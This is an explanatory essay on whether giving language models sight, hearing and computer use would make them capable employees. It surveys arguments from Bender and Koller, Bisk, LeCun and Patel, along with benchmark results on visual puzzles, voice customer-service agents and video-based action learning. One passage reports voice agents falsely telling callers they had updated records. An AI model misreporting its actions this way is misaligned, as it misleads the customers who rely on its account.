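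A good reply to the thought experiment is that Ruth learned about the world through her senses long before she joined the agency. She has smelled damp and stood in a flooded kitchen, so when a tenant writes that the carpet squelches, she has an idea of how much water that takes. The chat window limits what she perceives at work, but she still has that earlier experience. Models may fall short of her because they never had it.

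This reply does little to help the strong version of the extension claim. If Ruth's advantage comes from decades of seeing and touching, connecting a camera to a finished model won't supply it. Her past also doesn't explain all of her advantage. Everything she has learned since March about this agency, its plumbers and its tenants came to her as text.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they distinguish form, such as marks on a page or sounds, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and something outside language. They represent meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. Understanding someone means working out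 *i* from *e*. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains many examples of *e* but none of *i*.

They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, chatting by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, praise is a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't work out an answer, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

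Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the replies were useless. A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears, presumably because it has read a great deal about them, while the octopus had heard only two people's conversation. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help. They wrote that it makes no difference in principle, because people keep having new things to say and no stock of old exchanges covers them all. But later models also answer questions that nobody has asked before, which makes it hard to believe that they only retrieve stored exchanges. Someone could still argue that the chatbot doesn't understand its own advice, but an employer would care more about whether the advice works.

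The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training data also connected words to things outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment might learn what a stick is if it had a camera on the beach. Their argument therefore supports the weak version of the extension claim, that other modalities are necessary. A critic who holds that a text-trained model is the wrong base, whatever is attached to it, must also show that senses added later cannot repair what the model learned from text.

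### Five widening circles

Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman and colleagues come closer to explaining what would still be missing. *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) sorts the experience a system can learn from into five "world scopes", each wider than the one before:

1. a small, curated collection of text
2. text from the whole internet
3. perception, meaning pictures, video and sound
4. embodiment, meaning action in an environment and the results of that action
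5. the social world, in which a speaker has goals and what is said affects other people

"Experience Grounds Language" uses the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana to illustrate what a system could learn from handling objects that it may not learn from text or video. A system that has read the internet may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has also watched videos may know that an orange gives when squeezed, but will probably misjudge how much force is needed to squeeze it. Handling all three objects would teach it that an orange fits the hand like a baseball and peels like a banana.

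On this scale, adding video and audio takes a model only as far as the third scope. Computer use adds part of the fourth, since the model can see the result of a click. Chatbots are already in the social world, the fifth scope, because they talk to hundreds of millions of people, but their weights normally stay the same during those conversations. Ruth, by contrast, finds out that her reminder offended a tenant and words the next one differently. What Bisk and colleagues wanted from the fifth scope overlaps heavily with what Patel says is missing.

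The five scopes sort experience, and they don't prove that a learner has to go through all of them. A model that had read enough about oranges might answer the question well, but it would have more trouble packing oranges.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes a remark he made before leaving Meta in 2025, that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs." According to the article, some critics blame the structure of these models, and others blame the way developers train them.

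LeCun wants machines to have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. For example, someone about to pull a washing machine away from the wall can foresee the hose coming off, and turns off the water first. LeCun thinks text teaches too little of this because writers leave out what every reader already knows. He doesn't propose training a network to predict video pixel by pixel, because most of the detail is unpredictable, such as where each drop of water from the hose would land, and training on it would be wasteful.

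His proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns each video frame *x* into a shorter description. A predictor *P* takes the current description and an action *a*, and predicts the description of the next frame. Training makes the prediction error as small as possible:

$$\min_{E,\,P}\; \big\lVert P(E(x_t),\,a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The encoder can leave out the drops. It could also give every frame the same description, which would reduce the error to zero but make the system useless, so developers add a term or a training trick that keeps the descriptions different. To act, the system tests possible actions in *P* and chooses those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun thinks that a language model, which produces one token after another, doesn't plan in this sense, and that its errors compound much as in the calculation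 for Karpathy's nines. Here too, models that reason before answering can notice and correct a mistake.

After leaving Meta, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. In the same month, he and several colleagues published LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels and plans in simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. In September, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still saw no viable path from language models to human-level intelligence. LeWorldModel shows that this kind of training can work on a small scale, but it is far from being able to manage flats.

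LeCun has underestimated text before. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that pushing a table moves the object on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. Answering in words is easier than predicting exactly how a full glass will slide, but LeCun had said that text could not teach even the simple fact. His own systems often use transformers, as language models do, so he mostly objects to what the network learns to predict. One possible compromise is to have a language model and a world model work together.

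### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often supports his case with a calculation. In a post on X in March 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so two eyes deliver about 20 megabytes a second. He compared the total with the training data of a language model, which he put at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each. In talks in 2025 he used a larger body of text and a much lower rate for the optic nerve.

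| | March 2024 | 2025 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Both optic nerves, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Child's total after 57.6 million seconds | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Text used in training | 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes | 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes |
| Text total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total divided by text total | 58 | 1.3 |

LeCun rounded the first ratio to 50, and in the later talks he treated the two amounts as about equal. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues used measurements of signals from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. At that rate, most of the child's advantage in data disappears, though it is still striking that four years of seeing provides as much data as a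 large share of the public internet.

However, bytes are a bad measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes at the lower rate and learns almost nothing. One sentence, such as "the stopcock is under the sink", takes about 30 bytes and can help someone stop a leak before it ruins a ceiling. LeCun answers that redundancy helps, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to discover. He is right that nothing can learn from pure noise, but this means the value of the child's data lies in its regularities, which the ratio doesn't measure.

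People blind from birth are a harder test, since their eyes may deliver no picture at all, yet they reach normal intelligence. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes how blind children learned to talk much as sighted children do. One girl used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. LeCun accepts that people can become intelligent without sight, and even without hearing, but says that they can't do it without touch, which also carries a lot of data. That is a reasonable defence of learning from the senses in general, but it no longer relies on the calculation, which counted only data from the optic nerve.

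People learn from far less language than the largest models do. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person has encountered about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 30 trillion gets 150,000 times as much as a person. LeCun would say that the senses supply the rest. Patel thinks that people learn more from each example. Karpathy points to evolution, since a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth and can't have learned that from data of its own. Blind children fit the last two explanations more easily, though LeCun could still argue that they get the missing data through touch and hearing.

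Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, shares parts of both critical views. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. His new company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He would presumably expect adding a camera to help little if the model's weights never change.

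### Where they disagree about facts

Five questions of fact divide the people who hold the extension claim from Patel and Karpathy on one side and LeCun on the other.

1. **How well do models perceive once they have images, video and sound?** The extension claim needs ordinary engineering to bring them close to human level. LeCun expects lasting trouble with motion and physical cause and effect. Patel and Karpathy could live with either result.
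2. **Is there enough data to learn from?** Bricken thought that companies could collect what they need task by task. Patel thinks that much of a job exists only inside one firm and changes too quickly. For LeCun, ordinary video is plentiful, and developers train on it in the wrong way.
3. **How do models that can already see a screen and use a mouse do at real projects?** This is the nearest thing to a direct test. If senses were the main gap, success should rise sharply once models have them. Patel would expect good results on separate tasks and poor ones on whole jobs.
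4. **Can a model learn a particular job, stay on task for weeks and be trusted to act alone?** Patel and Karpathy stake most of their case on this. The strong version of the extension claim requires that the ability is already there or comes along with the senses.
5. **Can a language model with cameras and motor commands do physical work?** LeCun expects it to need a world model first. Patel blames slow learning here as well, since people learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training.

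## Whether models perceive well once they are given images, video and sound

When a model solves a problem in writing but fails it as a picture or a recording, the failure could occur at any step between the input and the answer. The results on Raven's matrices don't show which step, because whoever wrote the descriptions of the pictures had already decided what matters in them.

### Misreading the picture, or failing to use it

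Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having a model write the descriptions. They used puzzles in which several example pictures follow a hidden rule. The model described each picture without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule. It then tried to solve the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

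| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With the model's own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small coloured grids) | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO (drawn shapes) | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE (which objects make a board light up) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

In a further test on ACRE, the stronger GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 used them to solve the puzzles. Together they solved 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o solved alone. With good descriptions, LLaVA could evidently reason well enough to solve most of these puzzles.

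Wang and colleagues also read failed attempts and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. That figure is probably too high, because they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles.

Both of those models are now old, but *VRIQ* (2026) includes a similar analysis of newer ones on 209 visual puzzles. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, described about 85% of the puzzles correctly. When the description was correct, the strongest models still gave the wrong answer 9 to 12% of the time, or on 8 to 10% of all puzzles. So for these models, faulty descriptions affect more puzzles (about 15%) than faulty reasoning after a correct description, though a model can sometimes reach the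 right answer from a faulty description. GPT-4o described 92% of the puzzles correctly, more than either newer model, so this skill has not simply risen with general ability.

A model can also read a picture correctly and still make poor use of it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper from November, tests for this with problems that exist both as text and as an image of that text. Besides those two versions, the model gets a third, the text extracted from the image. If *A* is the share of correct answers in each case, the total loss from using images splits into two parts:

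$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{extracted}}) + (A_{\text{extracted}} - A_{\text{image}})$$

The first bracket is the performance lost to misreading. The second is the remaining loss, which the paper calls the reasoning-access gap. Every model did worse on images, although the extracted text was largely accurate. Models were more likely to solve a problem when they copied it out of the image and worked from the text than when they worked from the image directly. Reading images more accurately would not close this gap, but having the model write down what it sees before it starts might. This could partly explain why the descriptions helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

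Whether perception is a model's main weakness, as the results so far suggest, depends on how well the model reasons. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested whether 16 open-weight models could work out what defines an invented category from one picture that belongs to it and a few that don't. It also gave them accurate written descriptions of every picture's shape, texture and pattern. Even with these descriptions, ten of the models scored only between 0.46 and 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5. All but the smallest could apply a rule almost perfectly once they knew it, so the hard part was finding the rule. For most of these models, reasoning was a larger problem than perception. Perception was the larger problem for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of Google's models in the test. Correct descriptions raised its score to 0.849, while perfect reasoning about what it saw would have given 0.793.

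This fits the *VRIQ* result for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As models get better at reasoning, a larger share of their mistakes on picture puzzles comes from perception, even if their perception isn't getting worse.

### Why grid puzzles say little about sight

ARC-AGI is a series of tests built on puzzles with coloured grids. When an engineer enlarged some of these puzzles, models' scores dropped, which Khoja and Hiscott blame on perception. Whether this involves sight depends on how the model receives the puzzle. Developers often supply the grid as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour, which a language model can read as text without having to see anything. Wang and colleagues point out that this format makes a puzzle much harder for people, because the shapes disappear.

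Doubling the sides of a 10-by-10 grid turns 100 numbers into 400 and puts vertically adjacent squares 20 places apart in the sequence instead of 10. A model then has to track more numbers over longer distances to find the same shape. A better image encoder would not help with this, even though it can be called a kind of perception.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) shows that models' accuracy in reading a picture can depend heavily on its format. It tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on pictures of the same grids drawn with either typed characters or filled squares. When asked which cells were filled, the models got 84 to 91% of cells right with characters and 60 to 73% with squares.

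The second result is worse than it sounds. Between 10.7% and 41.8% of the cells were filled, depending on the grid, so a program that called every cell empty would get between 58 and 89% of them right. For this reason the paper also gives an F1 score, which combines how many of the filled cells the model found with how many of its reported cells were really filled:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

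Claude and ChatGPT scored 84% on this measure with characters, but no model scored above 39% with squares. The paper's explanation is that the models rely on something like text recognition to locate things precisely, so they are much worse at locating shapes that aren't text. Spreadsheets and web forms are full of text, so this weakness may matter less in an office than on a building site.

According to Fourati, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests are very different, so the scores don't form a trend, but models have clearly become better at working out rules that nobody has told them. Neither score shows whether a model inspecting a property would notice that a brown stain on the ceiling has grown since last month's photograph.

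### The same customer, in writing and on the phone

Customer service is a more realistic comparison, because the same job exists as written chat and as phone calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reuses 278 tasks from an existing test for text agents. The tasks include exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, changing a flight and sorting out a phone bill. The agent has to follow the company's rules and change the company's records through software tools, and it passes if the records are right at the end.

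For the spoken version, another language model played the customer and speech software read its words aloud. The caller and the agent exchanged sound in 200-millisecond slices, so they could talk at the same time. In the "clean" condition, callers had American accents and never interrupted. The "realistic" condition added other accents, street noise, lost fragments of sound, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. The researchers tested voice models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026.

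| Tasks | GPT-5, in text | GPT-4.1, in text | Voice models, clean | Voice models, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 45–71% | 30–45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28–48% | 30–40% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 20–58% | 18–40% |
| All | 85% | 54% | 31–51% | 26–38% |

The best voice model scored 34 points below GPT-5 even in clean conditions. Limited reasoning seems to explain this gap better than hearing does, because GPT-4.1 scored 31 points below GPT-5 while working in text. Unlike GPT-5, GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers, and a voice model has little time to reason because it must reply within about a second. The evidence is clearest in the telecom tasks, where GPT-4.1 completed only 34% in text and xAI's model completed 58% by phone.

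Hearing did matter in worse conditions. On the retail tasks, accents lowered the three models' scores by 10 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. With accents, xAI's model fell from 48% to 30%, but Google's fell only from 45% to 44%. The accents came from speech software, so real callers could give different results. The models also spoke or stayed silent at the wrong times. OpenAI's answered every time a caller spoke to it, but also reacted to nearly every cough and "mm-hmm". Google's failed to respond about a third of the time.

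Two people then reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that models had passed under easier conditions, and looked for the first serious mistake in each. They blamed the voice agent for 77 of the failures and the simulated customer for the rest. Faulty logic accounted for 29 of the 77 and mishearing for 26. In 12 cases the agent made something up, such as telling a caller that it had updated her address when it had not. Mishearing did the most damage at the start of a call, when agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the caller had spelled them out, and so could not find the customer's account.

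*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, 2026) found a much smaller loss from speech. It converted existing written tests of tool use into audio, with different speakers and background noise. On one test, the models it compared scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower when requests were spoken, usually because they misheard a detail such as a value they had to pass to a tool.

A small loss of this kind can still make long calls fail, because mistakes also compound over a call. An agent that mishears 3% of names, dates and order numbers gets all ten right only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰) in a call with ten of them. Human agents read the number back to catch such mistakes, and a model can do the same.

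### Better ears or more thinking

Voice scores rose quickly after those first tests. Sierra, the company where most of the benchmark's creators work, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that the best score went from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model of April 2026. The best text models score about 85%. Most of the rise, 29 points, came when xAI released a voice model that reasons.

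The exact figures depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave the same xAI model 52.1%. In late November, its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1.1 first with 82.8% and had xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. Older models on the list still have their scores from May, so these scores probably come from the original version of the test. If so, the best voice systems now do about as well by phone as the best text models did in writing last spring.

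The same leaderboard lists some voice models at two levels of reasoning, which makes it possible to separate how well they hear from how well they reason. It also includes a test with human callers, who make simpler requests, such as a dental appointment on Tuesday morning or two pizzas for under $45.

| Model | Customer service, little reasoning | Customer service, more reasoning | Simple errands, little reasoning | Simple errands, more reasoning |
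|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 68.6% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 30.8% | 39.8% | 84.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 38.0% | 45.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 26.2% | 37.7% | 74.6% | 71.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Live more than doubled its customer-service score when it had time to reason, though it presumably hears equally well either way. It also handled over 90% of the errands without reasoning, while talking to real people. So poor hearing can't be the main reason it failed most of the customer-service tasks without reasoning. But the errands probably need fewer exact details, and mishearing causes failures when it gets those details wrong.

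OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 uses one model to talk and a second, in the background, to reason and operate tools. It scored 59.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort in the background and 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. Astra itself takes no audio input, so this is close to what the extension claim describes, a text model that gains hearing and a voice. It worked rather well, but the 15-point difference between the two versions came from a better or longer-thinking background model, not from better hearing.

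Nearly all of these tests use artificial voices. *Talk2Agent* (2026) instead uses almost 32 hours of recorded human speech. The speakers give instructions, including file names, for 411 computer tasks. Software turns the speech into text, and an ordinary text agent tries to carry out the instructions. Since the agent stays the same, researchers can compare speech interfaces by how many tasks it completes. This is more informative than counting wrong words, because one wrong letter in a file name can make a task fail, while ten missing "ums" make no difference.

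### Tone, noise and published scores

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tests four commercial systems that take in sound directly, partly by checking what each reports about a voice. It leaves out chains that first turn speech into text, because they lose the caller's tone. A model that takes in sound directly may still interpret it poorly. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found uneven results across tasks that depend on how something is said. It also found that real accents, emotion and noise cause transcription failures that tests with clean speech don't reveal.

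High scores on clean speech may also be misleading because developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes preliminary work in which several models reproduced known errors in a test's official transcripts and filled in words that the researchers had masked in the recording. People also guess masked words from context, so that result alone would prove little, but the reproduced errors are much harder to explain unless the developers tuned the models to that test.

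Tests of voice agents mostly treat sounds other than speech as interference. In *τ-Voice*, for example, the agent is supposed to ignore a barking dog. But the property manager sometimes needs to know what a noise is, because a grinding washing machine may need a new bearing, while a rattling one may only have a coin in the drum. A voice agent could score 100% on every customer-service call and still be unable to tell these noises apart. The hearing tests in the AGI score cover more than speech, but GPT-5's result on them is over a year old.

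### Space, motion and physical events

Khoja and Hiscott compare the vision of earlier models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second and can tell that it shows a kitchen, but can't count the plates or work out how the table would look from the other side. GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the human average on part of SPACE, a set of spatial reasoning tests. On MindCube, where a model has to work out what a scene is like from a few views, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, up from GPT-4o's 38.8% but still below the human average.

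GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these numbers show how fast models were improving rather than how good they are now. If scores on SPACE had kept rising at the same rate, models would have reached the human average by the summer of 2026. But the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain, and *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, from February 2026, found that models still had basic trouble locating shapes.

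IntPhys 2 tests whether models can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. The best models of 2025 barely beat chance on it, so here there was hardly any progress to extrapolate. A viewer can study a still picture for as long as they like, but to notice that an object has vanished behind a screen, they have to remember it and expect it to come out again. LeCun's argument implies that models would struggle with this in particular. A score near chance fits his view, but it would also be expected if companies had not yet worked on this skill.

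With long videos, software usually passes only some of the frames to the model, to save tokens. At one frame per second, a spark that lasts a tenth of a second falls between frames nine times out of ten, and better visual perception can't recover it. A model that chooses which parts of the recording to view still needs some reason to look for the spark.

### Whether a new sense improves the rest of the model

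Besides giving a model another way to take in information, training on images or sound might improve what it knows and how it reasons in text. If so, the extension claim would be stronger than it appears from tests of visual perception.

*Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) compares language models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with existing human ratings. The ratings cover, for example, how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models agreed with people most on properties unrelated to the senses, less on sensory properties, and least on those related to movement. Models whose training included images came closer to people on visual properties.

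This is some evidence that a new sense changes what a model knows about words, as well as what input it can take. But the models with visual training also differed from the others in other ways, so the images may not explain the whole effect. And knowing that people associate a spanner with their hands is very different from knowing how hard to turn it. If a new sense mainly improves knowledge related to that sense, video will teach a model more about how leaks look but little about how a seized valve feels.

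Transfer in the other direction, from text to a new sense, matters more for the extension claim, because its supporters expect a model to apply the reasoning it learned from text to whatever it sees. The gap measured in *Seeing Isn't Enough* shows that models do this only in part. The paper suggests that this is because pictures, unlike text, reach the language model through an encoder and an adapter. Training may teach the model that a picture of a triangle means the same thing as the word "triangle" without teaching it to reason from the picture as it does from the word. If this hypothesis is right, the remedy is more or different training, and changing the camera or the encoder would not be enough.

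### How much of the gap is perception

In phone work, hearing now limits models less than reasoning does. Models that hear equally well score up to 38 points apart depending on how much they reason, while accents, noise and interruptions together lowered the scores of early 2026 voice models on retail calls by an average of 17 points. OpenAI's best voice score on Artificial Analysis' list rose from about 30% for its August 2025 model to 74.5% in November 2026. Most of that gain came from reasoning, but it took ordinary engineering and little more than a year, as people who hold the extension claim would have expected.

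At least for the strongest models, errors on picture tasks come more from perception than from reasoning. In *VRIQ*, faulty descriptions affected roughly 15% of the puzzles, and faulty reasoning after a correct description affected another 8 to 10%, so around 60% of these errors began with perception. Puzzles overstate that share for office work, where most of what is on the screen is text, which models see best. They may understate it for inspecting a flat. Spatial reasoning was improving quickly when researchers last compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. There is no comparable sign of progress in judging whether events in a video are physically possible, an ability that matters most for a model that has to watch people or machines at work.

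## What training data it would take to watch, listen and use a computer like an employee

A model that can read every figure in a rent ledger still has to learn which one to change and when. People who hold the extension claim expect developers to teach models this by collecting more of the right data. Video of people at work is plentiful, but most of it comes without a record of what they clicked or why, so the number of hours is a poor guide to how much a model could learn.

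### Four kinds of data

Suppose a letting agency records its property manager's screen and phone calls for a year, saving only the picture and sound. A model usually trains on plain recordings like these by predicting missing or later parts. It can learn what the accounting program looks like, that a menu opens beneath the pointer, and how callers sound when they are upset. It doesn't learn which keys the manager pressed.

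If the agency adds transcripts or written descriptions to the recordings, a model can learn which words go with which things, and so find the "Reconcile" button when someone asks for it. Online tutorials are especially useful for this because the presenter often explains each step aloud.

The agency could also install software that logs every click and keystroke and matches them to the picture. Recordings with actions let a model imitate the manager directly, since every screen comes with the move she made next. Hardly anyone logs their work like this unless somebody pays them to. (Robot developers have the same problem, because film of a pair of hands doesn't include the forces.)

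A model can learn to use a computer in a practice environment, without recordings of people. For example, it might work in a copy of an accounting program while other software scores the result by checking whether the ledger balances. The model can learn from its own mistakes and may find methods that no employee uses. But somebody has to build the copy and decide what counts as success.

### Why film of work lacks the clicks and the reasons

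Many people have posted videos of themselves using software. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent can't simply imitate these videos. The viewer sees the pointer move, but the file doesn't contain its coordinates. Typed words appear only as pixels, and nothing marks when an action begins or ends. Some actions aren't visible when they happen. If someone copies a sentence with a keyboard shortcut, the screen may look the same until they paste it into another document.

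The reasons behind the clicks are harder to recover. Lu and colleagues, of the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, found a way to infer the clicks but note that this leaves out the reason for each step. They had GPT-5 write a short "inner monologue" about what the person was trying to do, based on the action, the screen before and after it, and a transcript of what the presenter said within a minute of it.

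This probably works well for a tutorial, where the presenter says why he is opening the settings menu. It would work less well for the property manager, who gives a tenant two more weeks because he pays late every December but has always paid in the end. She doesn't say why when she changes the date, so GPT-5 could write that she did it to extend the deadline, which is true but would not help a model decide about the next tenant.

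### How a model can infer the clicks

*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a 2022 paper by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, showed at large scale how to infer actions from ordinary video. The researchers chose Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, because the internet is full of recordings of it. Their agent saw the screen 20 times a second and used a mouse and keyboard as a person does. Their method had four steps.

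1. Contractors played the game while software recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. This produced 1,962 hours of recordings with actions.
2. The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, a model that infers which action a person took between one frame and the next. On recordings it hadn't seen, it got 90.6% of key presses right and was very accurate on mouse movements.
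3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000, after removing stretches with logos, players' faces or other versions of the game. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame with its best guess at the action.
4. They trained the agent to predict each of those guessed actions from what had appeared on the screen so far.

The last two steps amount to

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_{\theta}(\hat a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad \hat a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

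where *o* is a frame, *â* is a guessed action, *p*<sub>IDM</sub> is the inverse dynamics model and π is the agent, whose internal numbers θ change during training. The agent sees frames only up to the present moment *t*, whereas the inverse dynamics model sees the whole clip up to *T*, including what happens next.

That difference is why the method needs so few labelled hours. If the letter K appears on the screen, someone almost certainly pressed K. To predict the K beforehand, a model has to know what the person is writing. Baker and colleagues found that learning to infer actions took about a hundredth as much data as learning to predict them. They also found that about 100 labelled hours, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough, while paying people to record 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

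### What imitation achieved in Minecraft

Through imitation alone, the agent learned to chop down trees, swim and make planks, but in an hour of play it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches players need to make most tools, compared with the contractors' 5.44. Nobody could tell the agent what to make, because it did what players tend to do, but Baker and colleagues could steer some versions a little after also training them on the videos' captions.

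Reinforcement learning greatly improved the results. The researchers first trained the agent further on videos of players starting a new game. The agent then played about 1.3 million games of up to ten minutes each, with a reward for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A skilled player usually takes over 20 minutes to get a diamond pickaxe.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | Human players |
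|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that practised in the same way without first watching videos learned almost nothing. Even collecting a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that presses or releases it at random each time succeeds with probability 1/2⁶⁰, or about once in a billion billion attempts, so it practically never gets the reward it needs to learn from. The other agent had already learned habits from the videos that it could improve with practice.

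### From a game to office software

Three projects have since applied the method to ordinary software. Lu and colleagues trained their inverse dynamics model on existing recordings of people doing computer tasks. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), from Google and Ohio State University, instead used logs from a program that clicked through live web pages. Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, went much further in early 2026 with a model called FDM-1, which the company describes in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*.

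| Project | Data with known actions | Video that the inverse dynamics model labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues (Minecraft) | 1,962 hours from contractors | about 70,000 hours |
| Lu and colleagues | recordings from an existing collection | 39,000 tutorials, yielding 1.52 million actions |
| Song and colleagues | about 600,000 automatic steps on web pages | about 53,000 tutorials |
| Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours from contractors | 11 million hours, of which FDM-1 trained on a portion |

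Lu and colleagues started with a small model that could already process images. It completed 9.3% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, after training on hand-labelled examples, and 15.8% after also training on the tutorials. Part of the rise seems to come from letting the agent do more work on each task during the test. Song and colleagues trained openly available models on their tutorials and report gains of up to 11 percentage points on an earlier version of the test.

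An agent can also consult a tutorial without training on it, much as an employee looks up a forgotten step in Excel. Song and colleagues had Gemini turn a request to double a video's maximum volume into the search "vlc increase max volume" (VLC is a media player), then gave the agent the steps from the videos that the search found. This method raised scores by up to 3 points. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) covers how to search for and select such demonstrations while the agent works.

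FDM-1 takes in continuous video at 30 frames a second, while these agents take in separate screenshots. FDM-1 can therefore learn movements such as dragging a shape in a 3D design program. Its inverse dynamics model can use minutes of earlier video to identify what somebody pasted. p(doom)'s openly available *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* takes in ten screenshots covering about two seconds and reports only the actions visible in them.

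Standard Intelligence compared agents trained on inferred actions with agents trained on the contractors' real actions. The agents trained on inferred actions did better at pointing and at operating buttons and menus, but improved more slowly at typing and understanding words. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors by the inverse dynamics model. All these comparisons use the company's own tests.

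FDM-1 also doesn't match the extension claim, because the company trained it without carrying anything over from a language model and it acts without first reasoning in words. Its tests cover typing, short-term memory, pointing and 3D design, so they don't show whether it could work out what a tenant owes. An employee needs to be able to use a computer and work out problems like that, and somebody would still have to combine the two abilities. Lu and Song's systems are closer to the claim, since both teams improved existing multimodal language models.

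### Recorded clicks are not very expensive

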